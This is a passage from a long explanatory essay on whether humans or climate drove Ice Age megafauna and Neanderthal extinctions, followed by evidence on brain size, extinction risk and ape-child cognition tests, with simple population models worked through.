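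Australia is a harder case. Researchers used to think its large animals died out about 20,000 years ago, near the coldest part of the last ice age. Scientific American's *Humans Drove Mammoths and Other Megafauna to Extinction* describes a study that moved the date back to about 46,000 years ago. *Collagen fingerprinting and sequence analysis provides a molecular phylogeny* reports that the continent had lost nearly 90 per cent of its land species above 44 kilograms by then, and that people arrived as early as 65,000 years ago. People and megafauna may therefore have lived together for almost 20,000 years, or for much less if people arrived later.

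Nobody has found a clear kill site in Australia either. *Australia's First Peoples* concludes that somebody cut the leg bone of an extinct kangaroo from Mammoth Cave after the bone had dried out, and more likely after it had fossilized, perhaps while collecting fossils there. The cut had once looked like a sign of butchery.

Dates like these have another weakness, because the last known fossil of a species almost certainly does not come from the last living animal. Scientists can partly overcome this problem by counting spores of dung fungi, which collect in lake mud each year. Svenning and colleagues cite a spore record from northern Australia that drops about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was stable. Similar records from North America drop about 14,000 to 13,000 years ago, before the sudden cold spell that many researchers blame for the extinctions there. But in south-eastern Brazil,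 the drop overlaps with a change to a wetter climate.

### Comparing countries

In *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (2014), Sandom, Faurby and colleagues mapped 177 mammal species weighing at least 10 kilograms that disappeared from the world or from a whole continent between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. They then compared the severity of the losses by calculating the share of large mammal species lost in each of 229 countries and similar regions.

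The team tested how well climate and human history predicted that share. They measured climate as the change in temperature and rainfall between the coldest part of the last ice age and today. They sorted the regions into three groups by human history: sub-Saharan Africa, where hominins evolved; the regions, mainly in Eurasia, that Neanderthals and other earlier hominins had reached; and Australia and the Americas, where *Homo sapiens* was the first hominin to arrive.

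Human history alone accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in large-mammal extinctions between regions, and climate alone for 20 per cent. Adding climate to human history improved the prediction only slightly. No part of sub-Saharan Africa lost more than 13 per cent of its large mammals, while Uruguay lost 78 per cent. California lost 21 species, or 53 per cent, although its climate changed relatively little.

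A plausible reason for the contrast is that African animals evolved alongside hominins and had time to adapt to them, while American and Australian animals first met humans who were already skilled hunters. Africa may also have lost its most vulnerable species earlier. The map is consistent with both explanations.

The 64 per cent is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 229 regions belong to only a few landmasses. Anything else that sets Africa apart from the Americas could produce a similar figure. Human history still mattered after Sandom and colleagues corrected for the similarity of neighbouring regions, but no correction can make up for the small number of continents. The comparison between South America and sub-Saharan Africa is stronger evidence. Their climates changed by similar amounts, yet South America lost far more of its large mammals.

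The study also tested a popular compromise, in which a changing climate weakened the animals and hunters finished them off. Sandom and colleagues found a link between greater climate change and greater losses only in regions that earlier hominins had reached. If the compromise were generally true, the link should also have appeared where *Homo sapiens* was the first hominin to arrive. They suggest that cold had kept earlier hominins out of northern Eurasia, leaving a refuge for large animals until *Homo sapiens* came.

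### Population sizes from DNA

Many large species survived, and their DNA contains a record of how their population sizes changed. An animal inherits one copy of its genome from each parent. In a smaller population, the two copies tend to descend from a more recent shared ancestor and differ in fewer places. The age of that ancestor varies along the genome, so geneticists can use a single animal's DNA to estimate how large its population was at different times.

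In *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023) estimated the past effective population sizes of 139 living species. Effective population size is the size of an idealised breeding population with the same genetic variety, and is usually well below the number of living animals. It fell clearly in 126 of the species (91 per cent), and most steeply in the largest. Across all species, the team's model gave a drop of about 3 per cent between a million and 50,000 years ago, and a further drop of about 89 per cent after that.

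Whatever killed the mammoths seems to have harmed the surviving species too. Otherwise, with so many competitors gone, the survivors should have had more to eat and grown in number.

Bergman and colleagues tested whether climate was responsible. They looked at how each species had responded to temperature and rainfall between 742,000 and 100,000 years ago, and used that response to predict its numbers over the last 100,000 years. The predictions were good at first but became steadily worse, and for the last 25,000 years they were far too high. In a separate comparison of 32 models, the most accurate used only the arrival and spread of *Homo sapiens*.

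The method is imprecise. Bergman and colleagues worked in 25,000-year steps, which could hide the effect of a short cold spell, and used only yearly averages of temperature and rainfall. A population that splits into separate groups can also appear from its DNA to have changed size when it did not. The team argues that such splits are unlikely to have affected so many different animals at about the same time. A bigger problem is that the decline in the Americas began before people are known to have arrived.

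According to *Mitogenomes revealed the history of bison colonization of Northern Plains*, the effective population of North American bison began to fall about 20,000 years ago and dropped almost tenfold, to about 2,500. By 5,500 years ago it had recovered to about 25,700, although people had been hunting bison for thousands of years. Human hunters therefore did not wipe out every large species they hunted, and climate or habitat must have mattered a good deal to bison.

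The ecologist Jens-Christian Svenning is an author of the review, the DNA study and the country study, so the three are not fully independent. But they use very different kinds of evidence, and a bias in the fossil record would not produce the pattern in the DNA.

### How a small kill rate can wipe out a species

It may seem unlikely that scattered bands with spears could exterminate animals across a continent. But hunters only need to keep killing slightly more animals than a population can replace, and a simple model shows how long its extinction would take. Let N be the number of prey animals, K the number the land can feed, r their maximum growth rate and h the share that hunters kill each year. The prey population then changes at this yearly rate:

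rN(1 − N/K) − hN

The first part is natural growth, which slows as the land fills up and stops when N reaches K. The second part is the loss to hunting. If h is smaller than r, the population shrinks until growth balances hunting, at K(1 − h/r) animals. If h is larger than r, the population dies out.

If r is 5 per cent a year, which is realistic for an animal like an elephant, and hunters kill 6 per cent a year, the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year even with plenty of food. At that rate, a population of 10,000 falls to one animal in about 920 years (ln 10,000 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 921).

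That is the slowest case. If the 10,000 animals fill their habitat at the start, crowding prevents natural growth and the population falls by the full 6 per cent in the first year. Half the animals are gone after about 15 years and nine-tenths after about 90. The last thousand take another 650 years to disappear, during which hunters kill only seven or eight animals a year on average.

Those numbers help explain why archaeologists have found few sites where people killed now-extinct animals, a common objection to human causation. Seven or eight carcasses a year, scattered over a large area, would leave very little to find after 12,000 years. The model also shows how a species could live alongside people for centuries while declining toward extinction. Svenning and colleagues reject the "blitzkrieg" version of the theory, in which hunters swept through a continent and quickly killed everything.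 Kill sites in South America alone span about 10,000 years.

If hunters kill 4 per cent of the population a year instead of 6, the species survives, but at only a fifth of its original number. A couple of percentage points can therefore separate extinction from a large permanent decline, which may be why the populations of so many surviving species in the DNA study shrank.

### Why the hunters did not starve

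Most predators could not keep up this kill rate, because their own numbers fall when prey becomes scarce. The remaining predators kill a smaller share of the prey, and once that share, h, drops below r, the prey recovers.

People escaped this limit even before farming, because they had other food. If the same hunters also kill 6 per cent of the local hares each year, and hares have an r of 100 per cent, the hares settle at 94 per cent of the number the land can feed. Hares, fish and plants can then support the hunters indefinitely, while the hunters go on killing any mammoth they meet. The mammoths' decline hardly affects the number of hunters, so h does not fall.

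Humans breed slowly, as did the large animals they wiped out, but slow breeding is dangerous only to a species that suffers the extra deaths. People killed far more large animals than large animals killed people, and no other animal killed humans at such a rate while living comfortably on other food.

The argument depends on hunters continuing to kill an animal after it becomes rare, which they may not do. In *The roles and impacts of human hunter-gatherers*, Dunne, Maschner and colleagues (2016) studied the Aleut people of the Sanak Archipelago in Alaska, where people have lived for about 7,000 years. The Aleut ate 122 of the 513 kinds of organism in the food web near the shore. They hunted sea mammals from kayaks in calm weather, gathered shellfish when the sea was rough and turned to salmon in summer. This switching can give scarce prey time to recover, and the team found no sign that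 the Aleut caused any lasting extinctions there.

Dunne and colleagues then added a human-like predator to about 100 simulated food webs with an average of 41 species. The predator ate many kinds of prey and switched between them as their numbers changed. On average, about four species died out. When the predator also hunted a tenth of its prey unusually hard, as people with good tools might, the losses rose to about six. They levelled off at about eight when it hunted half its prey that hard.

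A varied diet can protect prey or endanger it, depending on whether hunters leave rare animals alone. They may well ignore scarce shellfish, which take effort to find and provide little food. But hunters looking for something else could come across a ground sloth, which would feed a whole band. Subsistence hunters today also prefer large animals, so earlier hunters probably seldom let one go.

### The case for climate

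The best evidence for climate as the main cause comes from North America. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt used 521 radiocarbon dates from large animals and 938 from archaeological sites to estimate how the numbers of animals and people changed (*Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, 2021). Because a radiocarbon date can be wrong by centuries, they generated many possible sequences of events that fitted the dates and looked for patterns across all of them.

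Between 15,000 and 11,700 years ago, the number of large animals fell as the temperature recorded in Greenland ice fell, but it had no detectable connection with the number of people. Stewart and colleagues think the main cause was the Younger Dryas, a sudden cold spell that began about 12,900 years ago and lasted about 1,200 years. The difference between winter and summer grew, and in some places the vegetation changed within a century. Mammoths and other slow breeders may not have had time to adjust.

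Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, had compiled the same dates and analysed them with an older method. They linked three cases of extinction to hunting and five to climate, with the causes differing by species and region.

Pelton, Mackie and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate population proxies do not exist between 11.7 and 15 ka*, think the data are too poor for this kind of analysis. They judged that 114 of the 442 "human" dates from the main period did not come from people, and that including them made people seem to arrive too early and in too great numbers. Older bones are also more likely to have rotted away, so animals appear scarcer further back in time. Because the climate was generally colder then, this could create a false link between cold and low animal numbers.

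Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2022) removed the doubtful dates, shortened the period and got the same result. The shorter period included both warming and cooling, so they argue that a steady loss of bones cannot easily explain the link with climate. Their unchanged result answers the complaint about the human dates fairly well. The loss of bones is a harder problem because nobody knows how quickly bones decayed in different places and climates. Stewart and colleagues agree that the records are seriously limited and that larger datasets could change the answer.

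Even if Stewart and colleagues are right about the numbers, their result counts against only one version of the human explanation, in which a growing population of hunters kills more and more animals. In the harvest model, the prey falls from 10,000 to zero while the number of hunters stays the same, so there is no correlation between the two. Stewart and colleagues accept that a few hunters who targeted important species could have caused wider declines without becoming more numerous, and that people could have maintained their population by eating other foods.

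Anyone who blames the Younger Dryas for the extinctions also has to explain why animals that had survived many earlier cold spells died in this one. Elephants and their relatives had lived in North America for 16 million years. Svenning and colleagues point out that the climate changed just as fast, and sometimes more severely, in earlier ice ages. They also cite evidence from tusks that mastodons, which were relatives of elephants, matured at younger and younger ages in the last thousand years before they died out. This suggests that they had enough to eat, because hunger usually delays maturity.

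Climate and people may still have jointly caused extinctions in particular places. Smithsonian Magazine reports on a study of Southern California, where people lit fires that spread more easily in a warmer, drier climate and changed the region's plants and animals. Timmermann, Venugopal and Raia (2025), in *Quantifying the effects of climate change and human predation on the extinction*, simulated the extinctions with and without hunting. The megafauna died out only in the simulations with hunting, where warming at the end of the ice age sped up the extinctions by making more of Eurasia suitable for people.

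The result of a simulation like that depends on how deadly the hunters are assumed to be, so it cannot settle the question by itself. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* still calls the evidence for South America inconclusive, which seems fair for many individual species. But without a human cause, the worldwide pattern would require a separate climatic accident in each region, usually around or after the time people arrived, and with little effect on small animals. Human expansion was very probably the main cause of the extinctions, though not always mainly through hunting.

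### The disappearance of the Neanderthals

The Neanderthals also vanished as *Homo sapiens* spread. They had lived in Eurasia for hundreds of thousands of years. They were capable hunters who probably made fire, and their brains were on average at least as large as those of people today. Yet they disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of the main spread of modern humans into Europe.

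Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, explain this through culture and numbers. They started from a standard model of competition, which extends the growth equation used above. If N is the size of one group and M the size of its rival, N grows by:

rN(1 − (N + bM)/K)

Here b measures how much of the first group's food and space each member of the rival group takes. If b is 1 in both directions, the group with the higher K always replaces the other in the end, even if it starts much smaller. Gilpin and colleagues let K rise with a group's level of culture, since better tools and techniques let people get more food from the same land. They also let a larger population support a higher level of culture, so growth in either raised the other.

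In this model, a small group of modern humans could replace a larger Neanderthal population, even if the two species were equally intelligent, provided the group arrived with a sufficiently higher level of culture. This result depends on an assumed feedback between population size and culture, and researchers disagree about how strongly population size affects the complexity of tools. The model also does not establish that modern humans had this cultural advantage.

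Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration and random species drift*, gave neither species an advantage. In their model, small bands of Neanderthals and modern humans occupy Eurasia, and bands that die out are replaced by others. Without migration, a species that made up 10 per cent of the bands would have a 10 per cent chance of eventually taking over. But modern humans keep arriving from Africa and can return after every local failure. Neanderthals have no outside population to replace their losses, so given enough time they are bound to disappear.

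Kolodny and Feldman could not rule out this explanation under a wide range of assumptions. It would also explain why modern humans reached the Middle East more than 100,000 years ago without permanently replacing the Neanderthals. It does not explain why people kept migrating out of Africa while so few Neanderthals migrated into it. A larger African population would explain that, but we would still need to know why it was larger.

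*Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction* (Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues, 2019) simulated Neanderthal populations of 50 to 5,000 people over 10,000 years, without modern humans. Inbreeding alone wiped out only the smallest population. When the simulations also included Allee effects (the difficulty small populations have in finding mates and help) and random variation in births, deaths and the sex of children, even a population of 5,000 could die out.

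Neanderthals lived in small groups, and DNA shows that some were badly inbred. But they had survived in small numbers for a very long time, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if bad luck alone had wiped them out around the time modern humans arrived. Modern humans could have made small numbers and inbreeding fatal by taking good land and cutting Neanderthal groups off from one another.

Abrupt cold spells may also have contributed to the Neanderthals' extinction, though Neanderthals had survived many of them. *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (Timmermann, 2020) simulated climate, competition and interbreeding together. In the simulation, Neanderthals disappeared at a realistic time only when modern humans were considerably better at using scarce food. Interbreeding certainly happened, since people with ancestry from outside Africa usually get about 2 per cent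 of their DNA from Neanderthals. Some Neanderthals therefore became part of modern human groups, but interbreeding was only a minor cause of their disappearance in the simulation.

The wider diet of modern humans in Europe may have given them that advantage when food was scarce. If Neanderthals depended more on large plant-eaters, they would have been closer to the specialist predator in the harvest model, whose numbers fall with those of its prey. Modern humans could then have kept hunting the same herds after Neanderthals could no longer live on them. This is speculative, because Neanderthal diets varied from place to place.

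Modern humans did not have larger brains than Neanderthals, and none of these explanations requires that they did. Neanderthals might still have thought differently, since two brains of the same size can have different structures, and fossils are poor evidence of how well either species reasoned or learned. But a large brain was not enough to make a hominin dominant. *Homo sapiens* had brains of about the modern size at least 200,000 years ago, long before the wave of extinctions began. Something other than brain size changed in the meantime, perhaps culture, population size or the way groups worked together.

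## Brain size across species: what large brains cost and bring

The Neanderthals are only one large-brained species that died out, and other animals provide a much bigger sample. Biologists have compared brain size with lifespan, success in settling new places and extinction risk across hundreds of species. Large brains usually help individuals, but mammals with larger brains also tend to breed more slowly, which makes a species less able to withstand a new predator.

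### What a brain costs

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) gives the usual figures for humans: the brain makes up about 2 per cent of body weight but uses about 20 per cent of the energy the body burns at rest. Kilogram for kilogram, that is about 12 times as much as the rest of the body. A smaller gut may have saved hominins some of that energy.

Growing a brain is a burden too. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, points out that the human brain stops growing by the age of ten, long before the rest of the body does. Other apes do not prioritize brain growth this way. Growing the brain first may be why human children stay small, vulnerable and unproductive for so long.

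Researchers bred some lines of guppies, which are small freshwater fish, for large brains and others for small ones. The large-brained lines had 19 per cent fewer young. In *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016) wrote that they knew of no other experimental evidence that larger brains reduce the number of offspring.

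### What brain size measures

Elephants have much heavier brains than people, largely because big animals tend to have big brains. Biologists therefore use the encephalisation quotient, the ratio of an animal's brain size to the size expected for its body. For humans it is almost six. The table shows estimates for humans and their relatives from *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018). The figures for *Homo sapiens* are for women.

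| Species | Brain | Body | Encephalisation quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo habilis* | 0.60 kg | 32.0 kg | 3.85 |
| *Homo ergaster* (early African *Homo erectus*) | 0.85 kg | 56.0 kg | 3.55 |
| *Homo erectus* | 0.98 kg | 55.0 kg | 4.15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 1.16 kg | 54.2 kg | 4.97 |
| Neanderthals | 1.44 kg | 66.4 kg | 5.30 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 1.31 kg | 51.1 kg | 5.87 |

*Homo ergaster* had a brain about 40 per cent heavier than that of *Homo habilis*, but its encephalization quotient was lower because its body was 75 per cent heavier. That is a poor reason to think it was less intelligent. A species can also raise its quotient just by evolving a smaller body. Absolute brain weight, on the other hand, favours large animals and would rank elephants above humans. Neither measure takes into account how many nerve cells a brain has or how they connect.

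Brain size is still a useful rough guide to intelligence. Species with large brains for their bodies more often use tools and try new ways of getting food. Brain size works better for comparing hundreds of species than for ranking two.

### Birds with large brains

Cockatoos weigh about as much as spruce grouse and willow ptarmigan, but their brains are three to four times as heavy, according to Harvard Gazette's *Big brains better for birds* (2007). According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, large brains help animals cope with danger and hunger, so birds like cockatoos should have lower death rates.

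Sol, Székely and colleagues (2007), in *Big-brained birds survive better in nature*, compared brain size with the yearly death rates of adult birds in 303 wild populations from 224 species. Species with larger brains for their body size had lower death rates, after allowing for differences between regions and the tendency of related species to resemble each other. Minias and Podlaszczuk (2017), in *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds*, found that species with relatively larger brains also had longer maximum lifespans. Their study covered 384 species and allowed for clutch size and how long the eggs take to hatch.

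Such comparisons cannot show whether large brains lead to long lives or the reverse, since a long life gives a bird more time to use what it learns and so could favour a large brain. A Finnish study, *Predation risk in relation to brain size in alternative prey*, instead compared the heads of 486 individual small birds, some of which pygmy owls had caught. The birds that were caught had smaller heads, but only when the risk from owls was high. Small-headed birds were also more common in poor habitats, so some of them may have been easy to catch because they were underfed.

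People have released birds outside their native range many times, which is close to an experiment on how animals cope with unfamiliar places. In 645 introductions of 195 species, birds with larger brains were more likely to establish a population, after allowing for the effort people put into each release. *Smart Moves* found the same for amphibians and reptiles in six of seven world regions. In the seventh, Australasia, species with smaller brains did better, perhaps because food was too scarce to meet a large brain's energy needs.

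The pattern has other exceptions. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* found no sign that brain size affected which parrots settled in the United States. The only significant factor was how long ago a species had arrived. All parrots have fairly large brains, though, so this was a narrow comparison. Grouse are a better counterexample. Large-brained birds are unusually common in cold places with changeable weather, but *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* notes that small-brained grouse also live there all year, so a large brain is evidently not the only way to survive a hard winter.

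### Mammals at greater risk

The evidence on large brains is less favourable for mammals. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues compared the brain sizes of 474 species with their extinction risk on the IUCN's scale. They used path analysis, a statistical method that separates direct effects from indirect ones. A large brain might protect a species directly, because its members learn to avoid danger, but harm it indirectly by slowing its breeding.

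They found that large brains were linked to a higher risk of extinction through slower breeding, but found no sign that large brains protected species from it. For a given body size, mammals with larger brains had longer pregnancies, weaned their young later and had smaller litters. Longer pregnancies and later weaning went with a higher risk of extinction. Among the 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit, slow breeding again raised the risk. They found no pattern among the 40 species that had lost habitat without being hunted, but only 11 of those were threatened, too few to reveal much.

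Primates fared worst, and those with larger brains were at greater risk even after the team accounted for pregnancy, weaning and population density. The reason is unclear, but the finding counts against the theory that intelligence by itself protects a species from people.

### How a useful brain can endanger a species

A trait spreads if the individuals that have it leave more surviving offspring than others of their species. It can spread even if it makes the species less able to recover from a disaster. The growth formula used earlier, r ≈ ln(R0)/T, shows how.

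Suppose two species both have an R0 of 2 in good conditions, meaning a newborn female has two daughters on average. The small-brained species has a generation time of 7 years and grows by about 10 per cent a year (ln 2 ÷ 7). The large-brained species has a generation time of 14 years and grows by about 5 per cent a year. If hunters start to kill an extra 7 per cent of each population every year, the small-brained species keeps growing, but the large-brained one shrinks until it dies out.

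*Slowly but Surely* found that large-brained primates start breeding later, but more of their young survive to adulthood. Brain size affected survival about twice as strongly as body size did. A larger brain need not reduce the number of daughters a female leaves, but it still lowers the maximum rate at which a population can grow (r-max). Parrots show a similar tension. Parrots with larger brains live longer, according to *Coevolution of relative brain size and life expectancy in parrots*, but long-lived parrots are also more likely to be threatened.

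How much slow breeding matters depends on what is killing the animals. The biologist Eric Abelson studied carnivores that lived over the past 40 million years and found that species with larger brains were less likely to die out, except among the very largest animals. He had earlier found the opposite among living mammals. In UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores*, he suggests that people have changed which species go extinct.

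That explanation does not fit well with the extinctions of the last ice age, when people were already hunting. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* found that mammals with smaller brains were more likely to go extinct, after accounting for body size. Wariness may have helped animals survive spears but been little use against guns and bulldozers, though that is a guess. The result from Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues describes the present and may not apply to all periods of human hunting.

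Klotz makes a broader case against large brains, pointing out that horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years and sharks for more than 400 million. But these are whole groups of species, so it is unfair to compare them with the 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens*, a single species. Their survival shows that animals can do without a large brain, but not that a large brain is harmful.

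### How humans reduce the cost

Birds may avoid the mammals' trade-off between brain size and number of young because many have help raising their chicks. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues cite research that found a larger brain does not reduce the number of young when parents and other birds share the feeding of helpless chicks. Humans also share the feeding of their young, which is why forager mothers can wean early.

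Human helpers therefore weaken one of the two main links between a large brain and extinction in mammals. They do not remove the whole disadvantage, since women still start having children late. But without help, people would probably breed even more slowly than chimpanzees, so a species can sustain a brain like ours only if it shares childcare.

### Elephants, dolphins and other apes

Elephants, dolphins and the other great apes all have large brains and complicated social lives, but none of them dominates other species as humans do. Flinn, Geary and Ward note in *Ecological dominance, social competition, and coalitionary arms races* that alliances seem to matter greatly to survival and breeding among elephants, dolphins and orcas. Adult elephants and orcas also have little to fear from predators.

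Dolphins and orcas have no hands and live in water, where they cannot make fire. An elephant can grip a branch with its trunk but cannot make a spear. Chimpanzees have hands, use tools and hunt, but CARTA notes that they throw things at each other and apparently not at their prey. Chimpanzees and elephants also breed slowly. No other animal has built up nearly as much knowledge as humans have.

Each of these animals lacks several things at once, so the comparison cannot show which missing thing matters most. But an orca might be as good at solving problems as its brain size suggests and still have no way to store food for the winter or clear land for crops.

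### Dominance first, intelligence second

Richard Alexander proposed, roughly, that humans became dominant first and intelligent afterwards. Flinn and colleagues developed his argument because they thought the usual explanations for the human brain could not explain why it was unique. Many other animals hunt, live on savannahs and have survived the same climate changes. Social life alone didn't explain it either, since early hominin groups were probably no larger than those of other apes.

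Alexander proposed that hominins evolved greater intelligence because they competed with each other, once predators and hunger mattered less. In his account, the best way to beat rivals was to form alliances, which required working out what others knew, wanted and might do next. Those who did this better had more children, so the next generation faced cleverer rivals and needed to be cleverer still.

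Most evolutionary contests of this kind run into outside limits. A male guppy with a bright tail attracts more females, but also more predators. Hunting parties gain little from extra members once they reach a fairly small size. Flinn and colleagues argue that a dominant species had fewer such limits, and that an alliance always had reason to match its rivals.

The evidence for the hypothesis comes from fossils, brain anatomy and many unusual human traits, including helpless infants, menopause and ovulation without visible signs. Flinn and colleagues say that all its key parts had to evolve together and that the model fails if any one part fails. Some of these parts are very hard to test because ovulation and political alliances leave no fossils.

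The timing is easier to check. If Alexander was right, brains should have grown mostly after hominins became harder to kill and better at finding food. Stone tools did come before large brains. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* finds that the human brain became exceptionally large for our body size recently, and at an accelerating pace. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, found that brains grew mainly within species, rather than jumping in size when a new species appeared, and that they grew faster in later species.

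An arms race would produce this acceleration, but so would any self-reinforcing process. For example, if more culture makes learning more worthwhile, larger brains and more culture could each favor the other without any rivalry. Early hominins were also thinly spread, and carnivores still ate some of them half a million years ago. Evidence that brains grew quickly while groups rarely met, or while predators were still a leading cause of death, would count heavily against Alexander's explanation.

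### Calculating the brain that each challenge would produce

González-Forero and Gardner built a mathematical model that predicts how large the brain should be, which Alexander's hypothesis does not. In the model, a simulated female divides her energy among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. A larger brain lets her learn and remember more skills, which she uses to get more energy. González-Forero and Gardner based the energy each tissue needs on measurements of real people.

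In González-Forero and Gardner's model, a female faces four kinds of challenge: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, alone against another individual, and with a partner against another pair. They varied the proportions, let the pattern of growth evolve, and looked for the mix that produced adults with human-sized brains and bodies. In the best match, 60 per cent of challenges were alone against nature, 30 per cent were with a partner against nature, 10 per cent were between pairs, and almost none were between individuals. This mix produced a brain weighing 1.28 kg.

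These percentages show how common each type of challenge was, not how much it contributed to brain growth. Cooperation made up 30 per cent of the challenges but made brains smaller, because individuals could rely on a partner's skills and put less energy into their own. Competition often made bodies too small. Frequent competition could also make energy so hard to get that a large brain was no longer worth growing, and the simulated females bred early instead. The challenges that individuals faced alone against nature drove brain growth because, as McElreath explains, they do not get harder when competitors get smarter.

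This contradicts Alexander, though the model tests his idea in a very simplified form. It includes only females, they compete only for energy, and their alliances have at most two members. Flinn and colleagues had in mind large alliances, often of related men, competing for mates and territory as well as food. But their arms race still requires extra food, and the model shows that this requirement could stall it.

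McElreath admires the method but warns that some of the results depend on details, such as exactly how skill affects reproduction. In the model, human-sized brains evolved only when young people kept getting substantially more food as they became more skilled. Researchers have few measurements of how quickly skills improve with age. If young foragers gain little from further learning, the best-fitting version of the model is wrong.

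González-Forero and Gardner suggest that learning may remain worthwhile because culture lets a child draw on the skills of a whole population. Their model does not include culture, so this is speculation. The partners in the model are the same age and help each other get food, so the result is not evidence against shared childcare. Mammal species in which others help mothers with their young tend to have larger brains.

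### Brain growth as a by-product

*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) used a successor to this model to simulate evolution over many generations, starting from brains and bodies of about *Australopithecus* size. The model reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species. In the simulation, brains evolved to be larger because of a genetic link with ovarian follicles, the small sacs in which eggs mature, and not because natural selection directly favoured larger brains.

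In the model, genetic changes to how the body developed affected both the brain and late-stage follicles, so evolution enlarged the two together. The link appeared only when individuals faced a difficult environment and, apparently, had cumulative culture. The Konrad Lorenz Institute, where González-Forero has worked, says there was no direct selection for cognitive ability either.

This shows that an organ that uses a lot of energy can, in theory, grow without being the direct target of selection, but not that this happened in human ancestors. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) proposes choosing between models by how well they predict the growth of brains and bodies, both over evolution and during an individual's life. Genetic studies could also test the explanation. If they found no link between brain size and follicle development in people and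 other apes, the explanation would be much less convincing, though the link could have been stronger in the past.

### Smaller prey

In SciTechDaily's *New Evolutionary Theory* (2021), the archaeologists Miki Ben-Dor and Ran Barkai argue that hunting was the main pressure for larger brains. In their account, early humans specialised in very large animals and gradually killed them off, so their descendants had to catch dozens of gazelles to replace one elephant. Because gazelles are fast and wary, hunters needed better tools, quicker decisions and more knowledge of animal behaviour.

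The argument depends on two trends that occurred over roughly the same period. The average weight of land mammals in Africa fell from nearly 500 kilograms 2.6 million years ago to tens of kilograms shortly before farming began, while human brain volume rose from 650 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. At archaeological sites in East Africa, southern Europe and Israel, animals above 200 kilograms became rarer as brains grew. Ben-Dor says brains then shrank to 1,300 to 1,400 cubic centimetres after people took up farming, because catching a tame animal requires less intelligence.

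That last point is open to dispute, but the bigger problem is that a correlation with brain size is weak evidence of a cause, as it was for East Africa's carnivore extinctions. Barkai dates the largest brains to about 300,000 years ago, long before most of the large animals outside Africa disappeared. Neanderthals, who relied heavily on large prey, had the heaviest brains in the table above. Many other predators have lived on small, fast prey for millions of years without evolving anything like a human brain.

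Cause and effect could also run the other way, with larger-brained hunters killing off the biggest animals. Archaeologists could test this by dating the growth in brain size and the decline of large prey within a single region. If brains grew first, the scarcity of prey cannot have started the growth.

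## Experiments with apes, children and groups of adults

Brain size is a poor guide to what a particular species can do. Psychologists learn more by giving humans and other animals the same problems, to find out whether people are better at reasoning in general or mainly at learning from one another. In other experiments, adults take turns at a task so that each can build on what the previous person did.

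### One set of tests for children and apes

The best-known comparison is by Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia. The children had been talking for about a year and were several years away from starting school.

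In most tasks, an experimenter sat behind a table and hid a reward, and the child or ape pointed through a window or mesh to choose a hiding place. The physical tasks included tracking a reward as it moved, picking the larger of two amounts and using a noise to locate a reward. In the social tasks, participants had to follow a person's gaze, understand hints about where a reward was, copy a solution or work out what somebody was trying and failing to do.

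Herrmann's team expected the children to do better than the apes only on the social tasks, because they think humans evolved special skills for learning what their group knows. They call this the cultural intelligence hypothesis. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better on both kinds of task.

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
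| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding what others see and want | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The averages fit the hypothesis very well, but the individual tasks fit it less well. Children beat chimpanzees on three of the four causality tasks, including the one with the noise, where they scored 85 per cent and the chimpanzees 61. In the fourth task, each participant had one try at fetching a reward with a stick. Only 23 per cent of the children managed it, compared with 74 per cent of the chimpanzees. Without that task, the children would have led on causality by about 80 per cent to 63.

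The children's lead over chimpanzees in social skills also depends heavily on one task, learning from a demonstration, which had only three trials. Without it, the lead would fall from 38 percentage points to about 20. That is still a large gap, and learning from a demonstration is the social task that matters most for culture. But the clean split between physical and social skills partly reflects which tasks were included in the averages.

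Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans may instead be unusually good at understanding hidden causes of every kind, including the thoughts behind other people's actions. The result would then fit the cognitive niche hypothesis much better, since the same ability would help people both to design a trap and to learn from the person who made it.

### Problems with the comparison

A human experimenter ran every test, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage. The team replied that earlier studies using the same social tasks had found no sign that it mattered whether an animal's partner was a human or a member of its own species. They also measured how readily each participant approached new people and objects. The apes were bolder than the children, and boldness was unrelated to scores on the social tasks.

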